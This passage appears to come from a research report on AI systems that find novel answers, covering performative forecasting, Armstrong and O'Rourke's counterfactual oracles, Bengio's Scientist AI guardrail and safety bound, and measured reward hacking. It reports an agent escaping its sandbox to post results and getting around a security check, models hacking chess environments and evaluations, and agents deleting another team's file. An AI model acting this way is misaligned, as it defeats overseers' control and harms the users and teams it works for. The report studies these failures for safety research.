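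Their report, though, concludes too quickly that new obstacles require new ways of acting. It lists the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem among its examples of large projects, but the obstacles there are mathematical, and the usual way past one is another piece of mathematics, which is a novel answer. Likewise, GPT-5 got past the obstacles in Ginkgo's laboratory by producing another list of volumes, and people dealt with the rest. Somebody has to improvise in novel science, but people can choose how much of the improvising to give to the AI system.

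### Searching in some contexts and not in others

A system might also be inventive in its research without applying that inventiveness to anything else. In an unfinished written dialogue, Gillen and Matt MacDermott discuss a system that can complete a six-month machine learning project and knows how somebody could break into a server and take control of more GPUs. They disagree about how likely the system is to do this itself when it runs short of computing power.

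MacDermott thinks the system might never consider the idea. In his view, what a system knows is probably separate from what it reasons about strategically. It could choose chess moves by looking ahead but tell jokes by repeating ones it has heard, without regard to their effect. A model that learned research from human examples might combine human tactics in new ways and still treat its supply of GPUs as fixed.

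Gillen agrees that such a system is possible but doubts that training would produce it. Much of research is noticing that something is missing and finding a way to get it. A system that has practised this in thousands of settings will probably do the same when the missing thing is computing power. Gillen claims that in any genuinely novel six-month project he could find more than ten parts that are further from the training data than the GPU theft. MacDermott said he had no refutation.

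He had a counterexample to the idea that a system can use all its knowledge everywhere. Some language models can name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but can't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, even though it is the same fact. Gillen replied that the facts may be hard to retrieve, but that the habit of looking for what is missing is much more general.

They also imagined training a model to favour one scientist's style of research. MacDermott expected this to change which strategies the model came up with, but not its goal. Gillen thought this limit might not last, because after six months of reading other people's work, the model might notice that it rarely had certain kinds of ideas and practise having them.

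The catalyst company wanted a system that was inventive in chemistry but conventional in procurement. Training alone might produce one if MacDermott is right, but if Gillen is right, the company needs a boundary outside the model, like the software in Toronto that accepted or refused each of the agent's requests. An outside boundary seems wiser for now because it works in either case and current models sometimes cheat on tests in ways their examiners didn't block.

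### What the research of 2025 and 2026 supports

The recent results support the premise that hard problems require a strong search, but they count against Yudkowsky's view of which systems could carry one out. In his discussion with Shah, Yudkowsky described a future in which people "fiddled around with GPT-4 derivatives" and never got them to design interesting new things by reasoning in writing. Language models have since found the HAWK attack and proved the Riemann hypothesis. Their reasoning may still be unsafe. Developers now also train such models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and Gillen argues that a model that reasons at length in text may be running a second, planning algorithm on top of the language model. If so, language models already perform the kind of search Yudkowsky worried about, without being the new kind of machine he expected it to require.

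Ngo's hope that understanding would advance faster than agency has only partly held up. Models can have one ability without another, since some that can prove famous conjectures have scored close to chance when choosing between proposals for safety research. But companies want systems that can work for a long time without help, and they train models to do so. Claude took a week to find its attack on the weakened AES cipher, long enough for Ngo's imagined scientist to lose track of what it was doing.

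There is much less evidence that a search will favor harmful plans when people carry them out. Most known surprises, such as the program that deleted its target files, come from systems that acted directly. The oncologists who used the co-scientist could easily refuse its suggestions, because each was a familiar drug that a specialist could assess.

It is harder to decide sensibly whether to refuse an answer when it takes longer to understand than to find, as the AES attack did. Lean's kernel checked the Riemann proof, so people didn't have to understand it. The company has no similar way to check its 212 steps, because whether they are harmless depends on how dealers, suppliers and regulators will react. It can still choose the iron-nickel plan, but as planners improve, the plans its staff can understand will probably fall further behind the ones predicted to work best.

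## Predictors trained to have no stake in what follows

A forecast can bring about the event it forecasts. Suppose a bank's customers can read an estimate of the chance that depositors will panic and withdraw their money this month. Estimates of 0.2 and 0.99 could both be exactly right, because the true chance depends on how customers react to the estimate. If it is 0.2, most people leave their savings alone and the true chance is 0.2. If it is 0.99, people queue to withdraw their money and the true chance is 0.99.

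A common way to score a forecast p is by its squared error, which is (1 − p)² if the run happens and p² if it doesn't. Let f(p) be the true probability of a run once the bank has published p. The expected error is

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The left-hand term measures how far the forecast is from the truth, and the right-hand term measures how uncertain the event remains. Both forecasts match the truth, so only the right-hand term counts, and it is 0.16 for the forecast of 0.2 and 0.0099 for the forecast of 0.99. Selecting a system for the accuracy of its published forecasts therefore pushes it toward announcing the run, even if nobody intends this. A bank that tries ten forecasting programs for a year and keeps the most accurate may keep one that causes runs, which would be a novel means of forecasting them accurately.

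*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) calls a forecast a fixed point if it equals what the forecaster believes after announcing it. The forecast with the best expected score may not be a fixed point. If announcing 0.95 raised the chance of a run to 0.99, the forecast would be slightly too low, but its expected error of 0.0115 would be much lower than that of the honest forecast of 0.2. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) finds the same trade-off in a mathematical model, where minimising error after publication can favour biased estimates and push outcomes toward extremes.

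Developers can remove the push with a stop-gradient, a software operation that makes each training update treat the outcome as though the forecast had no effect on it. The update moves the forecast p toward f(p) and stops where the two are equal. *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* is named for this result. But training could still stop at either 0.2 or 0.99, depending on where it started. Either forecast would be honest, but whether the bank had a run would depend on that arbitrary starting point.

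### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed two remedies. It assumed the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and wants to escape, and at least one possible answer would persuade people to release it.

In their counterfactual oracle, a random event E occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automated system then waits to see what happens and scores the hidden answer. The reward is

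R = I_E · S(F, o),

where F is the quantity to forecast, o is the answer, and S is a score that is highest on average when o equals the expected value of F. I_E is 1 if the answer was hidden and 0 otherwise. On all other occasions the system shuts the oracle down with no reward before people read its answer. An answer that talked the bank's director into connecting the oracle to the internet would therefore earn nothing. The oracle does best by forecasting what will happen if nobody reads the forecast.

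Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the forecast was hidden, company number i earned 26 − i. When it was published, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast, so a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. For that company, only a published forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones, because publishing them made profits 30% higher than forecast.

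This kind of error is desirable in a warning. If a reactor has a 0.7 chance of leaking when nobody inspects it, a counterfactual oracle reports 0.7, the managers inspect the reactor, and the leak doesn't happen. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want the predictions to be self-defeating. It also describes a variant in which the answer is hidden only in an imagined world the system uses for planning, so nobody has to throw away real answers.

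In the original design, if the system hides one answer in a hundred, the oracle learns nothing from the other ninety-nine. The design also needs a way to find the correct answer on the hidden occasions. To learn whether a medical treatment works, somebody must test it even though nobody has read the oracle's answer. To score a hidden catalyst formula, an automated laboratory would have to make the compound, and a formula that fooled the measuring equipment, as Layzell's radio did, would score well. The design therefore suits forecasts better than inventions. When an answer is hidden, people must also not ask another oracle the same question, or the original oracle may forecast a world in which they read the other oracle's answer.

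Armstrong and O'Rourke's other remedy is the low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a list of answers that people consider safe. The list might be "yes" and "no", or every message too short to do harm. If the question is which of 11 shares will do best this week, the oracle could receive a reward of 1 for naming the best, 0.5 for the sixth and 0 for the last. It must maximize only its reward for the current question, since a series of harmless answers could add up to a harmful one. Having two oracles each supply half of a longer answer is risky for the same reason.

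People do read these answers, so a share may rise because the oracle named it. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle had given no answer. The list also limits novelty. If the company's chemists write down 32 formulas they would be willing to make, the oracle's choice may surprise them, but it will be a formula they already know. They would never have listed the iron-nickel compound, so the oracle could not have chosen it.

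### Separating what people claim from what is true

Both designs start with a system that pursues reward and are set up so that manipulation earns none. LawZero, the nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, hopes to train a system that never acquires goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal case for this design, called Scientist AI. Its central component is a Predictor, which takes a context x and a statement y and returns a probability, Q(y | x).

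The design begins with the training data. Suppose a supplier's brochure promises that a catalyst lasts five years. A language model trained on the brochure learns to imitate it. Scientist AI would instead store the record "the supplier claimed in its 2025 brochure that the catalyst lasts five years", which is true even if the catalyst fails in five months. Bengio and colleagues call this contextualization. They reserve plain factual statements for direct measurements, computed results and proven claims.

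A component called the Explainer then proposes reasons for the claim, and the Predictor assigns each a probability. One reason must be that the claim is true, and another might be that the supplier had excess stock to sell. This gives the Predictor practice at judging plain statements, although most of its data consists of claims. Users also ask their questions as plain statements, and should get an estimate of the truth instead of an imitation of what people say. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine the internet filling up with text declaring the Earth flat. An ordinary model would become more likely to say the same, while one trained on contextualized data would mainly learn more about the people who write such text.

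The target of training is the Bayesian posterior,

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n),

where D_n is the fixed set of n records and P_0 is the prior, a set of starting probabilities over possible causal models of the world that favours simpler ones. The training objective J is zero only if Q equals P_n for every question. Bengio and colleagues call such a Predictor honest, by which they mean that its answers depend on the evidence and not on what the answers will achieve. It can still be wrong if the evidence is misleading or scarce.

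The Predictor differs from the experiment-choosing systems that King built. When the chemists thought the tin and the crystal structure equally likely to explain their catalyst's speed, an experiment without tin was worth doing to help tell the two explanations apart. The Predictor would only estimate the chance of a fast reaction without tin, at 0.45, the average of the two explanations' predictions. Fornasiere and colleagues say it has no drive to find out which explanation is right.

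### Consequence invariance

The main safety requirement, consequence invariance, is that no part of training may reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of what its published answers bring about, or what somebody expects them to bring about. This rules out trial-and-error training on real outcomes. It also rules out choosing between saved versions of the Predictor by their accuracy after release, which is how the bank ended up with a program that causes runs. Developers may add later events to the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary records. Customers could still reintroduce some of the selection by dropping suppliers whose forecasts didn't come true.

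Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition. Let σ be a reshuffling of possible futures that leaves the past, and all the prior probabilities, as they were. If ν(Q_t | Q_{t−1}) is the probability that training turns one Predictor into another at step t, they require

ν(σQ_t | σQ_{t−1}) = ν(Q_t | Q_{t−1}),

where σQ is the Predictor Q with its futures relabelled. Training must treat two Predictors alike if they differ only by such a relabelling. The posterior P_n is unaffected by these reshufflings, and Bengio and colleagues prove it.

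In their example, a marker moves left or right along a number line, one unit at a time. The chance that it moves right equals whatever the Predictor announces, as long as this is between ¼ and ¾. Every such forecast makes itself true. A Predictor with a stake in the marker reaching +10 could announce ¾ whenever the marker was left of 10 and ¼ whenever it was right of it, and nobody could fault its accuracy. But swapping left and right is one of the permitted reshufflings, so an invariant Predictor must satisfy

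Q(right | marker at z) = 1 − Q(right | marker at −z).

If the predictor announces ¾ at 5, it has to announce ¼ at −5, which pushes the marker away from +10, so it cannot steer toward +10 from both sides.

But it can steer toward 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and say the protection depends on how many such symmetries the world contains. A bank run and a quiet month are hardly mirror images, so in the bank's case most of the protection probably must come from the rule against rewarding consequences. Exactly how that rule relates to the mathematical definition is still an open question.

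The Predictor must nevertheless understand that forecasts have effects. During training it answers questions such as "if the system published q, how likely would a run be?" A separate program, the scaffold, uses these answers to find a value that remains correct once published:

q = Q(y | x, do(publish q)).

Here "do" means that somebody sets the published value to q, whatever it would otherwise have been. For the bank, 0.2 and 0.99 both qualify. The scaffold must choose between them by a written rule that people can inspect, such as picking the value with less predicted harm, which is 0.2.

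Sometimes no forecast stays accurate once it is published. Suppose a reactor's managers inspect it only if the published chance of a leak is at least 0.5, and an inspection cuts the chance from 0.7 to 0.05. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the scaffold could publish the value closest to the resulting chance. Here that would be just under 0.5, which leads to the worse outcome because nobody inspects the reactor and the chance of a leak stays at 0.7. The managers should instead ask how likely a leak is if they don't inspect, which is roughly the question that a counterfactual oracle answers.

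### The guardrail and the scaffold

Before the scaffold releases an answer, the Predictor also serves as a guardrail. People specify a harmful event H. The guardrail withholds the answer q if

logit Q(H | publish q) − logit Q(H | publish nothing) ≥ α,

where logit p is ln(p / (1 − p)) and α is a threshold. If publishing a synthesis route would raise the chance of a poisoning from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the difference is about 2.3, so a threshold of 0.7, which is roughly a doubling, would block it. The rule assumes that silence is safe. In the reactor example, a misleading forecast and no forecast have the same result, so the guardrail would let the forecast through.

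A guardrail is only useful if people can trust its estimates. In the conference talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) admits that the Predictor might have knowledge that its answers don't reveal. Getting a system to report such knowledge is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Bengio argues that with enough data and computing power, the Predictor's confident statements would still be trustworthy. Future harm is uncertain, but the statement "the probability of harm, given the data, is below 1%" is either true or false. If the Predictor can't confidently call that statement true, the guardrail should block the action.

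Any agency is supposed to be in the scaffold, which can run searches, or take proposals from an untrusted agent and use the Predictor to estimate how harmful they would be. Fornasiere and colleagues compare this arrangement to proof systems in which a reliable verifier checks the work of a powerful but untrusted prover. Similarly, Lean's kernel checks whatever its elaborator produces. But people can read the kernel's code line by line, whereas the Predictor would be an enormous neural network, so the argument for its reliability has to be based on how developers trained it.

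### The safety bound

Training might pass through a dangerous Predictor on its way to P_n, and developers might stop there. Theorem 5.26 of the paper limits the probability of this at every step t:

ν_t(𝒜) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 𝒜 | The dangerous Predictors, meaning those that would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit even with the guardrail on, compared with a system that never answers |
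| ν_t(𝒜) | The probability that training has produced one of them by step t |
| Loss band | All the Predictors that score about equally well on the training objective J |
| R_shell | The largest share of dangerous Predictors in any loss band, before training, when the weights are random |
| C_bad | The most by which training multiplies that share within a band |

If dangerous Predictors are rare among equally accurate ones, and training doesn't favour them much, training is unlikely to produce one. For example, if at most one in a billion Predictors at any level of accuracy were dangerous, and training multiplied that share by at most 1,000, the probability of producing a dangerous one would be at most one in a million.

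The proof takes three lines. The probability of a dangerous Predictor is the sum, over all bands, of the share of Predictors in the band that are dangerous times the chance that training is in that band. Each share is at most C_bad × R_shell and the chances add up to 1, so the probability is also at most C_bad × R_shell. The theorem assumes only that C_bad is finite and that training never reaches Predictors that were impossible at the start. How useful the bound is depends on how small C_bad and R_shell are, and nobody can calculate either.

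For R_shell, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a mental-health chatbot gradually harms 100 users over 100 dangerous turns each, and the guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 turns. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. For C_bad, they argue that consequence invariance removes any signal that would lead training toward the dangerous Predictors, leaving only accidental correlations.

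They also assume that the prior and the data are neutral, and that a guardrail based on the perfect posterior would itself keep the total risk below the limit. Checking each answer doesn't guarantee the latter, because the risks from releasing many individually acceptable answers could add up to more than the limit.

The bound covers only a Predictor that is misaligned in itself. It excludes mistakes due to too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, attacks through crafted queries, interactions between several Predictors, and agents that people build on top. It also measures harm by the posterior's estimate, so a Predictor that recommends a poisonous compound may count as safe if nothing in the data reveals that the compound is poisonous.

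### Are dangerous predictors rare?

The figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ assumes that the mistakes are independent, an assumption Bengio and colleagues say they use only to give a sense of scale. But mistakes often have a common cause. If one Predictor in a million falsely believed that flattery never hurts anyone, and that one belief made it misjudge all 10,000 turns, the share would be at least 10⁻⁶. Bengio and colleagues concede in the appendix that the estimate can collapse if the harmful errors lie in directions where the training objective barely changes.

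Rarity also offers little protection when training selects for the rare thing. Bengio's talk uses the example of Go. If one move in a hundred is good and a game takes about 100 good moves, a random policy wins with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰. AlphaGo's training still found winning policies because it selected for winning. The safety argument therefore depends heavily on C_bad and on whether developers can keep consequences out of training.

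A harder version of the objection applies even if the predictor is never rewarded for consequences. *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that the model that best predicts the data probably plans, because planning is more general than rules of thumb. A commenter replies that predictors in practice fit past observations and extrapolate, and that building one doesn't require confining a planner. This is a fair description of how training works, but it leaves open what kind of model training produces. If good predictors tend to contain planners, dangerous predictors might be common in the bands developers want to reach.

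Bengio and colleagues answer that a hidden planner would have to reveal itself in the Explainer's reasons or make consistent errors, which the objective would penalise. They require safety questions to have a non-negligible weight in training, but the penalty could still be tiny. If that weight were 1% and the Predictor lied on one safety question in 10,000, the lies would affect only a millionth of the objective.

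In the online discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a commenter mentions drawing a network's weights at random until the network has a low loss, which people presumably wouldn't consider safer than ordinary training. R_shell is the share of Predictors produced this way that would be dangerous, in the worst loss band. Bengio and colleagues propose an experiment in which many Predictors are trained and narrow loss bands are searched for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

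### Predictors that model themselves

A predictor that understands the world will eventually work out that it is part of that world. Another commenter in the same discussion expects a powerful enough system to form hypotheses about itself, and thinks that a model trained to predict deceivers might notice that it could benefit from their methods. The commenter adds that several world models may fit the data equally well, in which case a superintelligent system could choose the one whose answers had the effects it preferred.

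Bengio and colleagues don't try to prevent self-modelling, since the Predictor can't forecast the bank run without it. They reply that predicting an effect is different from being selected for causing it. They also point out that the objective has a single best solution, which averages over the world models that fit instead of picking one. That answers the worry about free choice for a perfect Predictor, but a real one only approximates the solution, and the objective doesn't determine which errors it makes.

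LawZero's own research suggests that models can detect quite a lot about their own workings. In one experiment, researchers disturbed the internal activity of language models while the models read one sentence, then asked them which sentence it was. Models from three families, with 8 to 32 billion weights, could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. Developers use one of these disturbances, dropout, in training, so a model might be able to tell that it is being trained. These were ordinary language models, and detecting a disturbance is very different from pursuing a goal. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a Predictor won't know when it is being trained.

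### A specification and not yet a system

That study came out before the safety case, and as of November 2026, LawZero's research page lists no results from a trained Predictor. Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve but provide no algorithm for it. They also say that the Predictor should not start from an existing language model, so its developers would have to give up the easiest source of ability. They argue that, in principle, the contextualized data contains everything in ordinary training data, and a Predictor could recover a language model's next-word predictions from it. They describe this as an untested engineering requirement.

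*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* predicts that the design will always trail systems that explore, mainly because observations alone often can't distinguish causes from correlations, so a system that never intervenes learns causes badly. A commenter replies that the system can use the order of events, since causes come before effects, and people's descriptions of causes, which are usually correct. The data can also include the results of other people's experiments. But the objection still applies to new questions, for which nobody has done the experiment yet. In Branwen's example, choosing the experiments reduces the number of tests needed to find a temperature threshold from a thousand to ten. In response, LawZero would let the scaffold, or people, choose experiments using the Predictor's probabilities.

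Weaker performance could also undermine the safety argument. One participant in the discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that if a less agentic method yields less ability for the same computing power, developers who must reach a given level of ability will use more computing power, which may bring back some of the agency.

When an audience member asked Bengio which part might prove hardest, he named the risk that the Predictor's statements slowly come to mean something different from what people mean by them. He thinks this is unlikely and suggests testing for it.

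LawZero now has the money to test this. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports CAN$300 million in funding from the governments of Canada and Germany, and LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, the immediate goal is a guardrail that companies can attach to existing models, with a new model "maybe at the end". That order is sensible, but the bound will not cover a guardrail adapted from an existing language model.

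### Whether the scaffold brings agency back

A Predictor that has no goals can still be part of a system that behaves as if it had them. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* gives the example of someone who asks how to cure cancer and gets a list of steps that includes building an agent to do it. In the discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one commenter goes further and says that a system becomes an agent as soon as people act on its advice.

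A defender of the paper replies that powerful agents are worrying because they choose whatever outputs will bring about a particular result, and change those outputs if people try to prevent it. An oracle selects its answers for truth, so it doesn't change them to compensate when people plan to respond differently. This seems right except for self-fulfilling forecasts, which the defender sets aside. The defender agrees that a scaffold with a feedback loop could in principle create dangerous agency, but is much less worried about written plans.

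Bengio and colleagues reply that agency in a scaffold is at least explicit, because people can read the code. But people can know a selection rule without knowing what it will select. A scaffold could use the Predictor to estimate how likely each of a million plans is to halve the catalyst bill, and keep the most likely one. That rule would fit on one line, like Layzell's fitness formula, yet it might well select the plan with 212 steps.

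The guardrail would have to catch any harm in that plan, and the search makes this harder. Suppose a million of the effective plans are harmful, and the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful plan in 10,000. About a hundred then get through, and a search for effective plans that pass will find them. This can happen even if the Predictor is honest, so the bound doesn't apply. Bengio said in his talk that developers will also have to design the agents so that they don't exploit the guardrail's weaknesses. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions as a current research direction.

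The Predictor would be more useful for questions about an existing plan. The catalyst company's staff, for instance, could ask how likely a supplier is to go bankrupt within a year if they carry out the 212 steps, and how likely if they don't. If both answers were 0.02, the staff would have good reason to go ahead. But dealers keep most of their pricing private, so the Predictor's best estimates might be 0.3 and 0.2, and the staff would still have to decide whether that difference was acceptable.

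## Systems that reach answers by unforeseen actions

Scientist AI is still a design. Companies now mostly use agents to answer hard questions, so people can observe whether the ability to find novel answers also leads agents to novel means of acting. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described a case involving the internal model that had disproved the unit distance conjecture two months earlier.

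### A better schedule and where it went

OpenAI built this model to work on its own for very long periods. In an internal test it attempted the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Each step adjusts the small model's weights, and a number called the learning rate sets the size of the adjustments. Developers usually lower it toward the end of training, in a phase called the cooldown. OpenAI's model devised a cooldown named PowerCool, which follows a power law. A simple curve of this type is

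rate = r₀ × (share of the cooldown remaining)^k,

where r₀ is the rate when the cooldown begins. If k is 1, the rate falls in a straight line, and if k is 2, it is down to a quarter of r₀ by the halfway point. PowerCool led to a significant improvement. It was a novel answer, and anyone could check it by training the small model again.

The model had conflicting instructions about where to post the result. OpenAI had told it to use only Slack, a workplace messaging service, while the contest's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions. Its sandbox was supposed to block outside access, but after an hour the model found a weakness and submitted the result. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

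Every entrant submits to GitHub, so the destination was ordinary, but the way the model got there was novel. The conflicting instructions partly excuse the model, since a new employee might also have wondered which one to follow. But most employees who found the upload blocked would have accepted that or asked somebody.

OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it. Six later records, from 3,030 steps down to 2,890, cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the speedrun. Nobody seems to have been much harmed, although OpenAI lost the choice of whether to publish. If the model behind the submission had instead found the attack on HAWK, it could have made the attack public with the same hour of work, before anyone warned the designers.

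### Persistence

OpenAI attributes both the model's usefulness and its misconduct to persistence. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they hit a limit in their environment, but this one often kept trying. Thomas Bloom had given much the same explanation for the unit distance proof.

If each attempt at something succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

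1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each independent attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 5% after 10 attempts and 92% after 500. The formula is the same whether the system is trying to close a gap in a proof or escape a sandbox. A security team that had tested its sandbox only against models that gave up after ten attempts would have had little warning that a more persistent model could escape.

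Persistence doesn't explain why the model treated both kinds of obstacle as problems to solve. A sandbox is a deliberate restriction, and a system could in principle spend a week working on a missing lemma and still stop at the first blocked connection. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, which may account for part of what happened with GitHub. But forgetting instructions can't account for another incident, in which the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. After a security check stopped its first attempt, the model got around the check and openly told the user it was doing so.

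After incidents like these, OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further, and built a monitor that follows a whole run and can pause it, because a series of steps can be unacceptable even when each one looks fine. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. That category included a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on one machine, which had no effect only because it timed out.

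OpenAI then restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention in the several weeks before its July report. This is encouraging, but several weeks is a short record for a kind of failure that the earlier evaluations had not captured.

### Cheating on tests

Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. GenProg's empty list is an old example. In work on language models, people usually call it reward hacking or cheating. NIST traces the problem to reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with rewards. Developers have to design training tasks carefully, or a model may learn an unintended solution that earns a high reward.

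According to a preliminary account by OpenAI (2026), models the company was testing in July 2026 obtained solutions from another company's systems instead of working them out.

A model can also find a way around a task it cannot do. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Palisade Research had language models play chess against Stockfish, an engine they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 found no novel answer on the board and won no games fairly, but it hacked the game's environment in 88% of its runs. The older o1-preview attempted this in 36% of its 123 runs.

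The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where a model has to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system and may hack only within set limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts an out-of-scope or rule-breaking action as cheating if it serves as a shortcut to the goal. Every model sometimes attempted to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates over 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. Chance alone could easily produce the differences between the three OpenAI models, which are successive versions.

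AISI found no clear relationship between capability and the rate of cheating, and concluded that the details of training matter a great deal. The true rates may be higher, since the AI monitor that reviewed the runs can miss cheating. In the most extreme case, AISI had accidentally made a test impossible to solve. The model tried to get into AISI's evaluation systems and set off a security alert, though it did no damage. Like the chess games, this suggests that a model's rate of cheating depends heavily on whether honest work has any chance of succeeding.

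### The most capable models are not the worst

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, is good evidence that the strongest models do not cheat most, as they would if the ability to find novel answers always came with a habit of cheating. For each of 20 models, one of its tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a file store that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

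| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra, which cheated least, and Claude Fable 5.2 are the two models at the top of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks. The index is an imperfect measure of usefulness, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that neither model met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Cheating can also inflate benchmark scores, but that would favour models that cheat a lot, so it can hardly explain why GPT-6.2 Astra, which seldom cheats, is at the top.

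Models of similar capability can also cheat at different rates. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October, Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place on the index and Gemini 4 Argon brought Google closer to the lead than it had been since February. But the Gemini 4 models in Gray Swan's test cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, at least about twice the rate of Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 also cheated much less than the earlier Opus 5.

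### What a low rate leaves open

To cheat, a system has to find a forbidden shortcut and then use it:

P(cheats) = P(finds a shortcut) × P(uses it, having found it).

As an invented example, suppose one model finds a shortcut in 80% of runs and uses 1% of those it finds, while another finds one in 70% of runs and uses 90%. The first would cheat in 0.8% of runs and the second in 63%, matching the two extreme results in the table, even though the first is slightly better at finding shortcuts. The tracker therefore shows that a system can be very good at finding answers and seldom use forbidden means, but not that such a system is bad at finding those means. OpenAI's long-running model suggests that it may be very good at finding them.

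The cause of the difference is also uncertain, because the models differ in size, data and training methods. Isolating the effect of one of these would require training the same model twice with a single change. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, so chance may partly explain the exact order of the leading models, but it can't explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

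The scenarios are probably better at detecting familiar misconduct than novel means. Deleting another team's file is harmful, but system administrators have worried about it for decades. A truly new shortcut is harder to count because an examiner has to recognise it. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) notes that human inspection and AI judges can both be unreliable, and so plants detectable shortcuts in the tasks. This makes the count more reliable, but the designers foresaw any shortcut they planted. Efroni also tests whether warnings in the prompt can prevent shortcuts they don't cover.

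Tests that use short tasks may miss behavior that appears in long runs, as OpenAI's earlier evaluations did. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) links tasks into chains and uses chain length as a proxy for longer work. This seems a sensible start, though a chain of set tasks only roughly approximates a week of work on an open problem.

A rate measured on agents working alone may not hold for teams either. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents went on to cheat. The cheating also carried over to new problems, where the rate was 70% among agents previously exposed to an accepted cheat and 32% among those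 whose shared record had been empty. A company that runs hundreds of copies of a well-behaved model can't assume that each copy will behave as it did in Gray Swan's test.

Reports from ordinary use suggest a broader problem than cheating on a score. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user complaints about AI agents. An AI classifier labelled 43% of them as overeagerness and only 6% as reward hacking. It rated 41% as negligible and 3.4% as severe. Nobody has verified the complaints or knows how many other runs went well, so they can't be used to estimate how often such incidents happen. A smaller catalogue from the AI evaluation group METR, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and took steps to deceive.

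Even if the 0.8% rate is reliable, a company that ran an agent 10,000 times a day would get about 80 runs with cheating each day. AISI adds that more capable models could do more harm even at the same rate, because they may find shortcuts that are more damaging and harder to detect. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that cheating on low-stakes tasks is a warning about higher-stakes settings. That inference is reasonable, but good behaviour on low-stakes tasks is weaker evidence that a model will behave well when an honest approach fails on an important task.

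### Asking only for an answer

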